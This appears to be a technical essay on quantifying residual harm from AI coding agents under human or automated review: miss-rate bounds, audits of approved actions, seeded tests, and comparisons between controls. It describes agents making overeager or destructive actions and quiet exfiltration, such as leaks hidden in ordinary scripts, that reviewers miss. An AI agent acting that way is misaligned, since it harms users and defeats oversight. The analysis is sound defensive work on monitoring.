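The most severe categories usually have the fewest recorded cases, so the miss rates that matter most to expected harm are often the least certain. Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions to test auto mode on, because for each one Claude had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone had to capture and label it. The measured miss rate was 17%, with a plausible range of about 9–30%. Four times as many cases with the same miss rate would narrow that range only to about 13–23%.

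### Tests with no misses

Suppose a reviewer catches every harmful action in a test. The measured miss rate is zero, but a reviewer with a higher true rate could have been lucky. If the true rate is *m* and the *n* test actions are independent, the chance of catching them all is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

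Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the exact method to safety tests of language models. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still have a true rate of harmful answers of up to 0.57%. A model that gives one harmful answer per 1,000 prompts has a 73.1% chance of giving none in a 313-prompt test.

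Each observed miss increases the number of runs needed to show that the miss rate is low. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs trained by trial and error, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. By the same method, a test with one failure needs 77 runs and a test with two needs 105.

These bounds can change which category looks most important. Suppose a new reviewer checks ten test actions from each category in the running example. The last two columns use the 95% upper bound for each miss rate.

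| Category | Missed out of 10 | Estimated harm | Upper bound on miss rate | Harm at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt and recoverable | 1 | 8 | 39.4% | 32 |
| Irreversible deletion | 2 | 150 | 50.7% | 380 |
| Quiet exfiltration | 0 | 0 | 25.9% | 518 |
| All | 3 | 158 | | 930 |

Exfiltration contributes nothing to the estimate but more than half of the upper figure. The five exfiltrations would do 2,000 units of harm if nobody stopped them, so even a modest miss rate matters. The reviewer would have to catch 299 test exfiltrations in a row to bring exfiltration's contribution to the upper figure down to 20 units.

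The total of 930 isn't a 95% bound. All three miss rates are unlikely to be at their upper limits at once, but each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 15%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) discusses this problem for systems with many possible failures, none of which has yet occurred. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% among the categories. With three categories, the bound for exfiltration rises from 25.9% to 33.6%. With ten, the rule of three's 3/n becomes 5.3/n.

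Ten tests per category is very few. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package, evalstats, that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. Large tests can also contain less information than they seem to. Suppose someone writes ten harmful actions and generates 100 variants of each. If the reviewer's results on variants of the same action have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 cases provide about as much information as 92 independent ones. A test with no misses would then give an upper bound on the miss rate of about 3.3% instead of 0.3%.

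The rule of three also applies to the agent. If a log of 10,000 actions contains no exfiltration, the agent's true rate could still be about three in 10,000. Three exfiltrations with a severity of 400 each could cause 1,200 units of harm if an untested reviewer, who might miss all of them, did so. That is almost as much as the total in the running example.

Some kinds of harm may not be on anyone's list of categories. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates how often they will turn up by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions examined. If 500 sessions contain ten kinds of harmful proposal, four of which appear only once, then about 4/500, or 0.8%, of future sessions should contain a new kind. The method doesn't estimate how severe these unseen kinds are, so an analyst has to assume a severity.

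*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound for the same quantity. The researchers tested it by repeatedly drawing 3,000 sessions from a set of 4,961 coding sessions. Because they had already sorted all the failures in the set, they could compare the bound with the true chance of an unseen failure. The bound stays valid however often an analyst checks it, whereas someone who keeps testing until an ordinary 95% bound looks low enough will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

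### Cases that nobody noticed

All these bounds are valid only if the test cases are typical of the harmful actions the reviewer will face. Anthropic took its 52 cases from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes harmful actions that an employee approved and nobody noticed.

The estimate of expected harm can then be far too low. Suppose a company uses reviewer A from the running example and builds a test set from its incident log. Users later notice seven of the eight missed overt actions and two of the three missed deletions, but none of the three missed exfiltrations. The log then contains 86 blocked actions and nine misses, which gives a miss rate of 9.5% instead of 14%. For exfiltration, it contains two blocked actions and no misses. The recorded misses did 107 units of harm, but all 14 misses together did 1,358.

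Anthropic planted 1,053 commands in its study of testers. Auto mode missed 11.0% of them overall, but only 6 of the 143 that testers refused, or 4.2%. An estimate based only on the refused commands would have been less than half the true miss rate, which gives some idea of how much selecting commands this way could matter for auto mode.

If the same ratio applied to the 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate would be about 45% instead of 17%. There is no good reason to expect exactly that ratio, so it is clearer that 17% is too low than by how much. The 52 cases include actions that people flagged only afterwards, which may be harder to catch than those an employee denied on sight.

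Anthropic also used the 52 cases to tune the classifier's first stage and to compare different choices of what the classifier should see. Systems usually do better on the cases used to tune them than on new ones, so this is another reason to suspect that 17% is too low.

### Auditing a sample of approved actions

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate screening tests. Patients with an abnormal scan usually have a biopsy, while most patients with a normal scan don't, so doctors never find many of the cancers that the scan missed. This problem is called *verification bias*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the positive results makes a test look better at finding disease than it is.

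Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a widely used correction in 1983. It takes the share of patients found to have the disease among those who were checked and applies it to the unchecked patients with the same test result. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
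|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

If we count only the patients who had a biopsy, the scan appears to miss 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. The corrected estimate is 50 of 117, or 43%.

The same method works for an agent's reviewer if someone audits a random sample of approved actions. Take OpenAI's snapshot of 720 reviewed actions and scale it up a hundredfold, to 71,300 approvals and 700 denials. Suppose that auditors check every denial and find that 350 of the blocked actions were harmful. They also check 2,000 approvals at random and find four harmful ones. (The audit results are invented.) The estimated number of harmful actions among all the approvals is

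71,300 × 4/2,000 = 143

and the estimated miss rate is 143 / (350 + 143), or 29%. Without the correction, the auditors would have counted four misses among 354 harmful actions and reported 1.1%.

The corrected figure is very uncertain, because each harmful action in the sample represents about 36 in the log. Finding four harmful actions in a sample of 2,000 is compatible with a miss rate between about 10% and 51%. Even if the auditors had found none, the rate could have been as high as 23%.

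Cronin and Vickers show that this is a general weakness of the method. In their example, the estimated miss rate falls from 23% to 13% if biopsies find one missed cancer instead of two. In a simulation of 5,000 patients, of whom a tenth were checked, the corrected result was about as precise as that of a study that checked all of its 100 patients. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported no missed cases after correction, where one missed case would have raised the estimated miss rate from 0% to 30%.

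Auditors can get a more useful estimate by checking some kinds of approved actions at a higher rate than others. Suppose that 1,300 of the 71,300 approved actions sent data outside the company. The auditors check all 1,300, plus 700 of the remaining 70,000. Each leak they find counts once, and each harmful action they find in the second group counts 100 times. The second count will be rough, but finding one more or one fewer overt, recoverable action there changes the estimated harm by only 100 units, a quarter of the harm from one leak. Auditors should sort the actions by logged network traffic instead of by command, because a leak hidden in an ordinary script would otherwise fall into the second group.

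The correction also requires auditors to choose approvals at random within each group. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that results remain biased if doctors use other information about patients to help decide whom to check. Actions that users have complained about are more likely than others to be harmful, so auditors shouldn't include them in the random sample. They can put these actions in a separate group and check all of them.

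Auditors also miss harm, even though they can take their time and see what the action did. If they recognise only half of the harmful approvals, the true miss rate in the example is 45% instead of 29%. False alarms make the estimated miss rate too high. An auditor who wrongly labels one in 1,000 harmless actions as harmful would produce about two of the four apparent misses, so a second person should check every apparent miss.

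### Seeded test actions

A *seeded test action* is a harmless imitation of a harmful proposal that an organisation puts into the review stream. Because the organisation already knows the correct verdict, it can count misses that nobody would otherwise notice. It can also create as many imitation exfiltrations as it needs. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases partly because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones.

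Many airports do something similar with *threat image projection*, which adds X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to those of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one airport over four years. The system added a fake threat to 2.9% of the bags.

The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who detected more of the fake images tended to do better on these tests too, and each standard deviation increase in that detection rate was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fake images. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend using the images to compare screeners or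 track performance, but warn that a screener who catches 90% of them shouldn't be expected to catch 90% of real threats.

This difference matters because an estimate of expected harm needs the actual miss rate. If reviewers missed 10% of seeded exfiltrations and 21% of equally severe real ones, an estimate based on the seeds would be less than half the true harm. An organisation could run a small number of very realistic tests, as the airport did, to estimate how far the miss rate on its ordinary seeds is from the actual rate.

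#### Making the tests realistic

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images with fake threats. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The same picture of a gun could look more or less convincing depending on where the system added it. The screeners found these problems in 65% of images with a threat added to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those with a threat added to a bag.

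For an agent, the surrounding session matters in the same way. A command to upload customer records would stand out while the agent is correcting spelling mistakes, but might look normal during work on a data export. The safest starting point is to take a real harmful proposal, change the names and destinations, and place it in a session like the one where it occurred. If the real action was hidden in a script, the test action should be too. People who know the work can then try to distinguish the test actions from real proposals. If they succeed more often than chance, reviewers may be recognising the tests instead of the harm.

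Seeds can also become less useful as reviewers learn to recognize them. At the airport, screeners' detection rate on the fake images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had become more familiar with the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

#### Inserting them safely

A test must do no damage when the reviewer approves it. Some precautions follow from that:

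- The software should discard the test action whatever the verdict, and the agent should never receive the result.
- The action should name only fake files, dummy credentials and addresses that the organisation controls, in case the software fails to discard it.
- If the test replaces the text of a real prompt, as in Anthropic's study, the reviewer must still judge the real action afterwards. Airport screeners likewise examine the bag again without the fake threat.
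- The log should mark the test so that nobody later counts it as an incident.
- Reviewers should know that tests occur, but not when.

Airport systems tell screeners immediately whether an image was a test. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger describe messages for caught tests, missed tests and alarms where there was no test. These messages help people learn, but Buser and colleagues note that screeners who see threats only in tests may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no test image. A developer who blocks a real leak and learns that it wasn't a test could likewise conclude that the action was safe.

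#### Keeping them rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so adding tests can change the miss rate they are meant to measure. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed data from millions of rounds of a phone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

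Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested seeding directly. In one experiment, students searched for a rare T or O among similar letters, with and without extra test displays, in either order. When all the test displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In another experiment, four fifths of the test displays contained the same letter. Detection of that letter in the real displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance.

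When the students had test displays, these made up a quarter of everything they saw, which is much more than any workplace should use. Finding a letter is also far simpler than judging a command. Still, the results suggest that if an organisation seeds only destructive commands, its reviewers may look for those and get no better at catching exfiltration. The measured miss rate would then improve while most of the expected harm remained. Seeds should therefore include every category that contributes much to the total expected harm.

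Researchers disagree about whether frequent tests increase false alarms. Becker and colleagues found almost no change, while *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets raised both detection and false alarms. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, professional screeners' readiness to call something a threat changed with how common threats were. An organisation should therefore measure false blocks before and after it starts seeding.

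Suppose one in 1,000 reviewed actions is really harmful. Adding tests at the airport's rate of 2.9% would make apparent threats 30 times as common. Adding one test per 1,000 actions would only double their frequency, but collecting 100 tests would then take 100,000 reviewed actions. Forty developers who each see 50 prompts a day would need 50 working days, and each would see two or three tests. The 100 tests would be enough to estimate a miss rate for the team, but not for any one developer. Buser and colleagues found that even a rough ranking of individual screeners required about 100 tests each.

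The organisation can check whether seeding changes developers' behaviour by giving half of them twice as many tests as the others. If the two groups have similar miss rates, seeding probably has little effect, though a small difference would be hard to detect.

Testing doesn't make an automated reviewer more vigilant if it judges each request separately, so testers don't need to limit how often they test it. They can replay saved sessions with a harmful action inserted. They should start from a fresh copy each time, because earlier denials in a session could affect what happens next.

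### Dividing a fixed number of tests

Realistic tests take time to write, so an organisation usually has to decide which categories need them most. Let *N* be the number of harmful proposals in a category, *s* their severity, *m* the miss rate and *t* the number of tests. The measured miss rate has a variance of *m*(1 − *m*)/*t*. The category's estimated harm is *N* × *s* times that rate, so the variance of the total is

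Σ (*N* × *s*)² × *m*(1 − *m*) / *t*

One more test in a category reduces this variance by about (*N* × *s*)² × *m*(1 − *m*) / *t*². If that reduction is larger in one category than in another, moving a test to the first category makes the total more precise. The best division is therefore the one where the reduction is the same everywhere, which happens when

***t* is proportional to *N* × *s* × √(*m*(1 − *m*))**

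Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*. For the running example with reviewer A and 200 tests, it gives

| Category | *N* × *s* | √(*m*(1 − *m*)) | Product | Share of tests | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt and recoverable | 80 | 0.30 | 24 | 2% | 4 |
| Irreversible deletion | 750 | 0.40 | 300 | 23% | 46 |
| Quiet exfiltration | 2,000 | 0.49 | 980 | 75% | 150 |

Exfiltrations are only 5% of the harmful proposals but receive three quarters of the tests. This division gives the estimate of total harm a standard deviation of about 92 units. Dividing the tests equally would raise it to 125, and dividing them in proportion to the number of harmful proposals (160, 30 and 10) would raise it to 315. The organisation would need about 2,300 tests under the proportional division to match the precision of the best division.

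The formula uses the miss rates that the tests are meant to measure, but rough guesses are usually good enough. If the analyst assumes a 50% miss rate for every category, the shares become 3%, 27% and 71%. Entering a measured rate of zero would be a serious mistake, because the formula would assign no tests to that category. After ten exfiltration tests without a miss, for example, the analyst could use the upper bound of 25.9% instead.

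With only four tests, the analyst is also unlikely to detect that overt actions are much harder to catch than expected. Giving that category 15 tests and allocating the rest by the formula increases the standard deviation only from 92 to 94. If tests cost more in some categories than in others, the analyst should divide each category's product by the square root of its cost per test.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a way to adjust how effort is divided among groups of questions while testing a language model. The method stops testing a group once its range of plausible scores is narrow enough and spends the remaining effort on more uncertain groups. A test of a reviewer could do the same, but the rule should use the uncertainty in each category's harm, because a range of ten percentage points in the miss rate corresponds to a range of 8 units of harm for overt actions and 200 for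 exfiltrations.

However, examining more of the agent's logs may be a better use of time than testing the reviewer again. If the five exfiltrations are a count from one log of 10,000 actions, the agent's long-run average could plausibly be from 1.6 to 11.7 per log. With reviewer A, this uncertainty alone gives the expected harm a standard deviation of about 540 units, almost six times the standard deviation left by reviewer uncertainty after 200 well-divided tests.

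### Borrowing information from similar categories

When several categories have only a few tests each, an analyst can treat their miss rates as related and use *partial pooling*, which moves each category's measured rate towards the average, furthest where there are the fewest tests. Combining all the tests into one rate would ignore real differences between categories, and estimating each rate separately would give too much weight to chance. *Knowing When to Stop* recommends partial pooling for evaluations with uneven numbers of tests because it gives more stable estimates than either of those methods.

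The *beta-binomial model* is a common way of doing this. In effect, it adds some imaginary tests at the average miss rate to each category:

pooled miss rate = (misses + *k* × average rate) / (tests + *k*)

where *k* is the number of imaginary tests. The model estimates *k* from the data, and it will be small if the categories differ a lot.

Suppose a reviewer faces six test leaks by email, six by file upload and six through a public repository, and misses none, one and two respectively. Estimated separately, the miss rates are 0%, 17% and 33%. With *k* = 6, the pooled estimates are 8%, 17% and 25%. These are probably closer to the true rates, since the three kinds of leak are similar and six tests are too few to show that the reviewer never misses a leak by email.

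But pooling can produce a large error when the severe category's miss rate differs greatly from the average. Suppose an analyst tests reviewer A on five exfiltrations, of which A misses three, and pools the result with the other categories using an average rate of 14% and *k* = 20. The estimated miss rate for exfiltration falls from 60% to (3 + 2.8) / 25, or 23%, and the estimated harm falls from 1,200 to 464 units. With 150 tests and 90 misses, the pooled estimate would be 55% and the estimated harm 1,092 units.

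Partial pooling has this weakness because it reduces the overall error in miss rates across categories without accounting for severity. Here, an error of one percentage point in the miss rate matters 25 times as much for exfiltrations as for overt actions. If the reviewer is unusually good at catching a severe category, pooling will instead raise that category's estimated miss rate and overstate the harm.

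Pooling is safer among categories whose harm is about equally conspicuous to the reviewer, such as different kinds of leak hidden in scripts, with obvious deletions kept out of that group. A *mixture model* infers such groups from the results, so the estimated rate for a category with many misses moves towards the rates of other difficult categories instead of the overall average. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies both kinds of model to repeated tests of a single AI system. With five trials per task, its mixture model's estimates were close to the results from 80 trials per task. However, a mixture model needs many categories, and three or four are not enough to show that one belongs to a different group. With so few categories, the analyst should calculate the harm with and without pooling. If the two totals would lead to different decisions, the severe category needs more tests.

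## What does a full calculation look like, and what can it decide?

Suppose a coding agent proposes 100,000 actions, 1,000 of which are harmful, and a human reviewer sees every action. The miss rates in the following table come from scalex.dev's browser game and are the only measured inputs. The number of harmful proposals and their severities are assumptions. One unit of severity is a loss equal to an hour of a developer's work.

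| Category | Harmful proposals (assumed) | Miss rate (measured) | Missed actions | Severity (assumed) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | 700 | 11.7% | 81.9 | 10 | 819 |
| Persistent changes | 100 | 23.8% | 23.8 | 30 | 714 |
| Exfiltration or code execution | 150 | 33.4% | 50.1 | 100 | 5,010 |
| Scope violations | 50 | 35.0% | 17.5 | 50 | 875 |
| All | 1,000 | 17.3% | 173.3 | 27.5 (mean) | 7,418 |

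The expected harm is about 7,420 units. Exfiltration makes up 15% of the harmful proposals and supplies 68% of the harm.

### Two errors in opposite directions

Multiplying the averages in the bottom row gives 1,000 × 17.33% × 27.5, or about 4,770 units. This is too low because the reviewer is best at catching errors in the mildest category. The missing 2,650 units come from the covariance between miss rate and severity.

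Someone without the category rates would probably use players' mean accuracy across the whole game, 66.3%, which implies a miss rate of 33.7% and an expected harm of about 9,270 units. That estimate is too high because the agent in the example mostly proposes destructive commands, which players usually caught. Replacing 17.3% with 33.7% adds about 4,500 units, which more than offsets the missing covariance.

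The overall figure of 33.7% is also strange, because the four category rates can average 33.7% only if at most about 6% of the threats were obviously destructive. One possible explanation is that it is an average over players, some of whom saw fewer threats than others.

Because the two errors partly offset each other, a bad method can come close to the right answer by luck. Using a simple average of the four miss rates, 26.0%, gives an estimate of 7,143 units, which is within 4% of the correct total. The same method would be far off with a different mix or different severities.

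### Putting ranges on the inputs

The game recorded so many decisions that chance hardly affects its miss rates. They still need ranges, mainly because developers at work might not miss the same share. The other inputs are guesses, so they need ranges too.

In this simulation, each input follows a lognormal distribution whose mean is the value in the table. The 90% range runs from half to twice the median for most inputs, and from a fifth to five times the median for the severity of exfiltration.

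1. Draw the number of harmful proposals in each category. For exfiltration, 90% of the draws fall between about 69 and 275.
2. Draw one multiplier and apply it to all four miss rates, because an inattentive reviewer will probably do worse in every category. The miss rate for exfiltration usually falls between 15% and 61%.
3. Draw a severity for each category. For exfiltration, it usually falls between 12 and 310.
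4. Calculate the harm in each category and add up the four results.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the totals.

The mean is still about 7,420, but half of the totals are below about 5,100, and 90% fall between about 1,700 and 20,000. To find out which input matters most, fix one at its mean and see how much the spread shrinks:

| Fixed input | Standard deviation of total harm |
|---|---|
| None | 8,660 |
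| Severity of exfiltration | 4,180 |
| All four miss rates | 7,340 |
| Number of exfiltrations | 7,730 |
| All numbers and severities in the other three categories | 8,600 |

Finding out how severe an exfiltration would be is therefore worth much more than measuring the reviewer's miss rates again. Learning everything about the number and severity of the other harmful actions would barely help. This ranking depends on the ranges used for the inputs. If the severity of exfiltration were known as well as the other inputs, the miss rates would matter most, because they affect all four categories.

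A simpler check is to change one input at a time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) does this in a simulation of errors in US food-assistance payments. It assumes by default that the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Lowering either rate to 60% had almost the same effect, leaving 17 jurisdictions that could reach the target with AI-only review. This check doesn't show what happens if both rates are lower than expected.

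The simulated range also doesn't cover a reviewer who has stopped reading. At the 86.4% miss rate of Anthropic's testers, the harm would be 23,760 units, and with no review it would be 27,500. Reporting these as separate scenarios is clearer than widening the range to include them.

### Choosing a reviewer without exact severities

Choosing between two reviewers may not require a precise severity for each category. Suppose an agent makes 95 harmful proposals that are overt and recoverable, and 5 that are quiet. As in the earlier example, reviewer A misses 10% of the overt ones and 60% of the quiet ones, while reviewer B misses 20% of each.

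| Reviewer | Overt actions missed | Quiet actions missed | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 3 | 12.5% |
| B | 19 | 1 | 20% |

B misses 9.5 more overt actions than A and two fewer quiet ones, so B is better if a quiet action is more than 9.5 / 2 = 4.75 times as bad as an overt one. Two managers who disagree about whether a leak is 20 or 400 times as bad as an overwritten file should still both choose B.

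The break-even point depends on the mix of quiet and overt actions. If only one harmful proposal in 100 were quiet, it would rise to 9.9 / 0.4, or about 25, and the two managers would disagree. False blocks can also change it. If B's extra false blocks do as much harm as 10.5 overt errors, B is better only when a quiet action is more than (9.5 + 10.5) / 2 = 10 times as bad as an overt one.

When a comparison uses ranges, each simulation run should give both options the same values for the inputs they share. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to deploy, shows the difference this makes with an invented example. Without monitoring, a system's expected loss over 100,000 sessions is between 1,000 and 12,000. Monitoring would prevent between 25.2% and 57.6% of that loss, whatever its size, so it would save between 252 and 6,912.

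But if an analyst calculates a separate range for the loss with monitoring (424 to 8,976) and subtracts it from the range without monitoring, the saving appears to range from −7,976 to 11,576. The negative values come from assuming that the system fails rarely without monitoring but often with it, and monitoring reduces the loss whenever both calculations use the same failure rate.

### Which change avoids the most harm?

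An organisation can improve the agent, send more of its actions to the reviewer, improve the reviewer, or ban one kind of action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that the same failure can justify different controls in different deployments. The report leaves the choice to the organisation, which can use a harm calculation to help make it.

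To compare these options, we can add a coverage gap to the four-category example. If a broad allow rule lets 30 of the 150 exfiltrations run without review, along with 9,000 harmless actions, the harm rises from 7,418 to 9,416 units.

| Change | Harm left | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| A hard rule stops half of all exfiltrations | 5,912 | 3,504 |
| The reviewer sees every exfiltration | 7,418 | 1,998 |
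| The agent makes 20% fewer harmful proposals of every kind | 7,533 | 1,883 |
| The reviewer's miss rate falls by a quarter in every category | 7,812 | 1,604 |

The hard rule ranks first as long as an exfiltration has a severity above about 24. Below that, improving the reviewer is best because it also reduces the other kinds of harm. Improving the agent and reviewing every exfiltration would together avoid 3,482 units of harm, less than the 3,881 found by adding their separate effects, because they would prevent some of the same harm.

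The hard rule's lead also depends on which exfiltrations it stops. The table assumes that the rule and the reviewer fail independently, but both may recognise only the obvious leaks. Srivastava recommends using bounds when nobody has measured the overlap. The chance that two controls both fail can be no higher than the failure rate of the better one. If the rule stopped only exfiltrations that the reviewer would have caught anyway, it would help only with the 30 that run unreviewed, avoid 1,500 units and come last. If it stopped as many as possible of the exfiltrations that the reviewer misses, it would avoid 5,508 units. Before relying on such a rule, the organisation should test it on leaks that got past the reviewer.

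#### The cost of false blocks

Stricter reviewers usually block more safe commands. In the game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

In the example, the reviewer sees 90,000 harmless actions. If each false block takes ten minutes of the developer's time, 9,624 extra false blocks would cancel the 1,604 units that a better reviewer saves. The improvement is therefore worthwhile only if the extra false blocks amount to less than about 11% of the harmless actions. If each false block wastes an hour because the agent sits idle until someone notices, the limit falls to about 1.8%.

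#### Effects on the other categories

Each change can also affect miss rates or coverage elsewhere. Removing the allow rule would send 9,000 more harmless actions to the reviewer. Reading them would take only 25 hours at ten seconds each, but the extra prompts could make a tired reviewer less careful. The gain of 1,998 units disappears if every miss rate rises by 27%, for example from 33.4% to 42.4% for exfiltration. An automated reviewer could avoid most of this problem. OpenAI reports that Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often in Auto-review mode than in manual approval mode.

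A better agent can also make its reviewer less careful. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this in 540 sessions where an AI reviewer checked an AI's draft. The instructions set the time to check one line at 3 minutes and the loss from a missed error at 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%. When the stated chance was 5%, 54% of reviewers checked every line, and when it was 2%, three quarters checked nothing.

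Skipping the check at 2% was reasonable, since the expected loss was only 12 minutes. But it means we shouldn't assume the miss rate will stay the same when the agent improves. In the four-category example, a 37% rise in every miss rate would cancel the benefit of 20% fewer harmful proposals. The experiment tested one model that was told the error rate, so the effect could be different for people, or for reviewers who have to guess the rate.

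Hard rules can lead users to turn off other protections. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to run an action that auto mode never approves, such as exfiltration, must leave auto mode or run the command personally. If a similar rule annoyed some users so much that they switched off all review, leaving about 16% of otherwise typical sessions with no protection, total harm would return to 9,416 units.

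### Published calculations

No assessment published in 2026 seems to multiply measured agent error rates by measured reviewer miss rates for each category of action. The closest is *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026), which defines expected loss as the chance of a failure, times the chance that a failure leads to harm, times the average severity of that harm.

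Their worked example uses invented numbers for an AI system that handles 1,000 credit applications a month. The system makes errors in 3% of them, and each harmful error costs $50,000 on average. With little oversight, 85% of the errors take effect, for an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. Human review reduces that share to 15% and the loss to $225,000. If the review costs $100,000, the net saving is $950,000.

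This calculation uses a single category and assumes that the errors people miss are no more severe than the others. Even if they are more severe, review would still pay for itself unless the 4.5 errors it lets through each month cost more than about $261,000 each on average, over five times the assumed severity. In an example in *R-BED*, adding an independent limit check to a system raises the average severity of the remaining harms from 60 to 70, because the check mostly stops the smaller ones. These numbers are also invented, and Srivastava says that nobody has tested the method in practice. Srivastava also warns that a standard formula for monitoring understates the remaining harm if the monitor mostly catches failures that would have been harmless.

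### Do the numbers give false precision?

Risk models often produce figures that look far more exact than their inputs. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) give a warehouse robot a residual risk of 2,563,283. They explain that their scores are only for comparison and don't correspond to money or physical damage, but seven digits make the score look like a measurement of one or the other.

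Srivastava and Sah analyse the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. They treat that loss as an expected loss, divide it by the product of an assumed maximum exposure of $500 million and an assumed 0.9 chance that a failure causes harm, and conclude that the update had a 98% chance of failing. But one loss isn't enough to estimate the chance of failure, because the same accident could have happened to a firm whose updates fail once in 1,000 times.

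The total of 7,418 units has the same weakness if reported alone. "Probably between 2,000 and 20,000, mostly from exfiltration" is a more honest summary. The range still depends on judgement and omits any category that nobody thought of. Where the evidence is too thin for an estimate, Srivastava recommends saying so instead of entering zero.

Even without assigning severities, choosing the reviewer with the lower overall miss rate assumes that a leak and an overwritten file are equally bad, which is less defensible than a rough estimate. The estimates can be even less precise if they only need to be compared with a break-even point. If all the plausible severities fall on one side of it, the decision is clear. Otherwise, the organisation needs better evidence, or the two options are close enough that the choice matters little.

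### Is an average the right test for a catastrophe?

An average can look acceptable even when one outcome would ruin the organisation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a safety score based on the chance of a violation times its average severity. The paper treats safety as a separate constraint and leaves this score out of its overall reliability measure, because averaging would hide rare disasters.

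Their safety score is itself an average, though. It weights low-severity violations at 0.25 and high-severity ones at 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. If the high-severity violation is the deletion of a company's only customer database, few people would consider the two agents equally safe.

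An organisation can respond by setting a separate limit for its worst outcomes. Suppose that one exfiltration in 500 would cost 20,000 units, enough to close the company. The average severity of 100 can already include these leaks, since they contribute only 20,000 / 500 = 40 units to it. The agent would propose 150 / 500 = 0.3 of them per 100,000 actions, on average. If the reviewer misses 33.4% of them, about 0.1 get through, and the chance of at least one is

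1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%

The company may find this unacceptable whatever the total expected harm. To keep the chance below 1%, the miss rate for these leaks would have to be below about 3.4%. The reviewer would need to catch 88 realistic test leaks in a row to show this with 95% confidence. The 3.4% limit depends on the assumption that one exfiltration in 500 is catastrophic, which is hard to check.

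Srivastava recommends setting such limits before testing. In one invented example, a company will run a restricted pilot of a customer-service agent only if tests show that at most 10% of forced attempts at an excessive refund would succeed. None of the first 25 attempts succeeds, but the upper bound on the success rate is 13.7%, so the tests don't settle whether the rate is within the 10% limit. After the company adds an independent check, none of 60 attempts succeeds, and the upper bound falls to 6.0%. That is low enough for the pilot, but a general release would need a much lower limit.

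Insurers and banks often use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) combines CVaR with the ordinary average loss to price insurance for AI agents, but its simulated sessions provide no direct evidence of how often agents cause insurance claims. Srivastava would calculate a figure like CVaR only where there is a defensible distribution of losses. Otherwise, the organisation should describe a severe but plausible scenario, such as a shared fault that makes many agents leak data at once, and ask whether it could survive, which doesn't require a probability.

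Limits can also apply while the agent is working. *RATION* (2026) describes an access-control system that tracks measurable risks as they accumulate during a task. In simulated environments, the system improved security while still letting agents do their work.

A product can also give its most dangerous actions a different kind of review. Anthropic recommends that users check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even with auto mode. This adds protection only if users read the approval prompts much more carefully than Anthropic's testers did. An organisation that relies on this review should seed test actions among its production changes and measure the miss rate for those changes separately.
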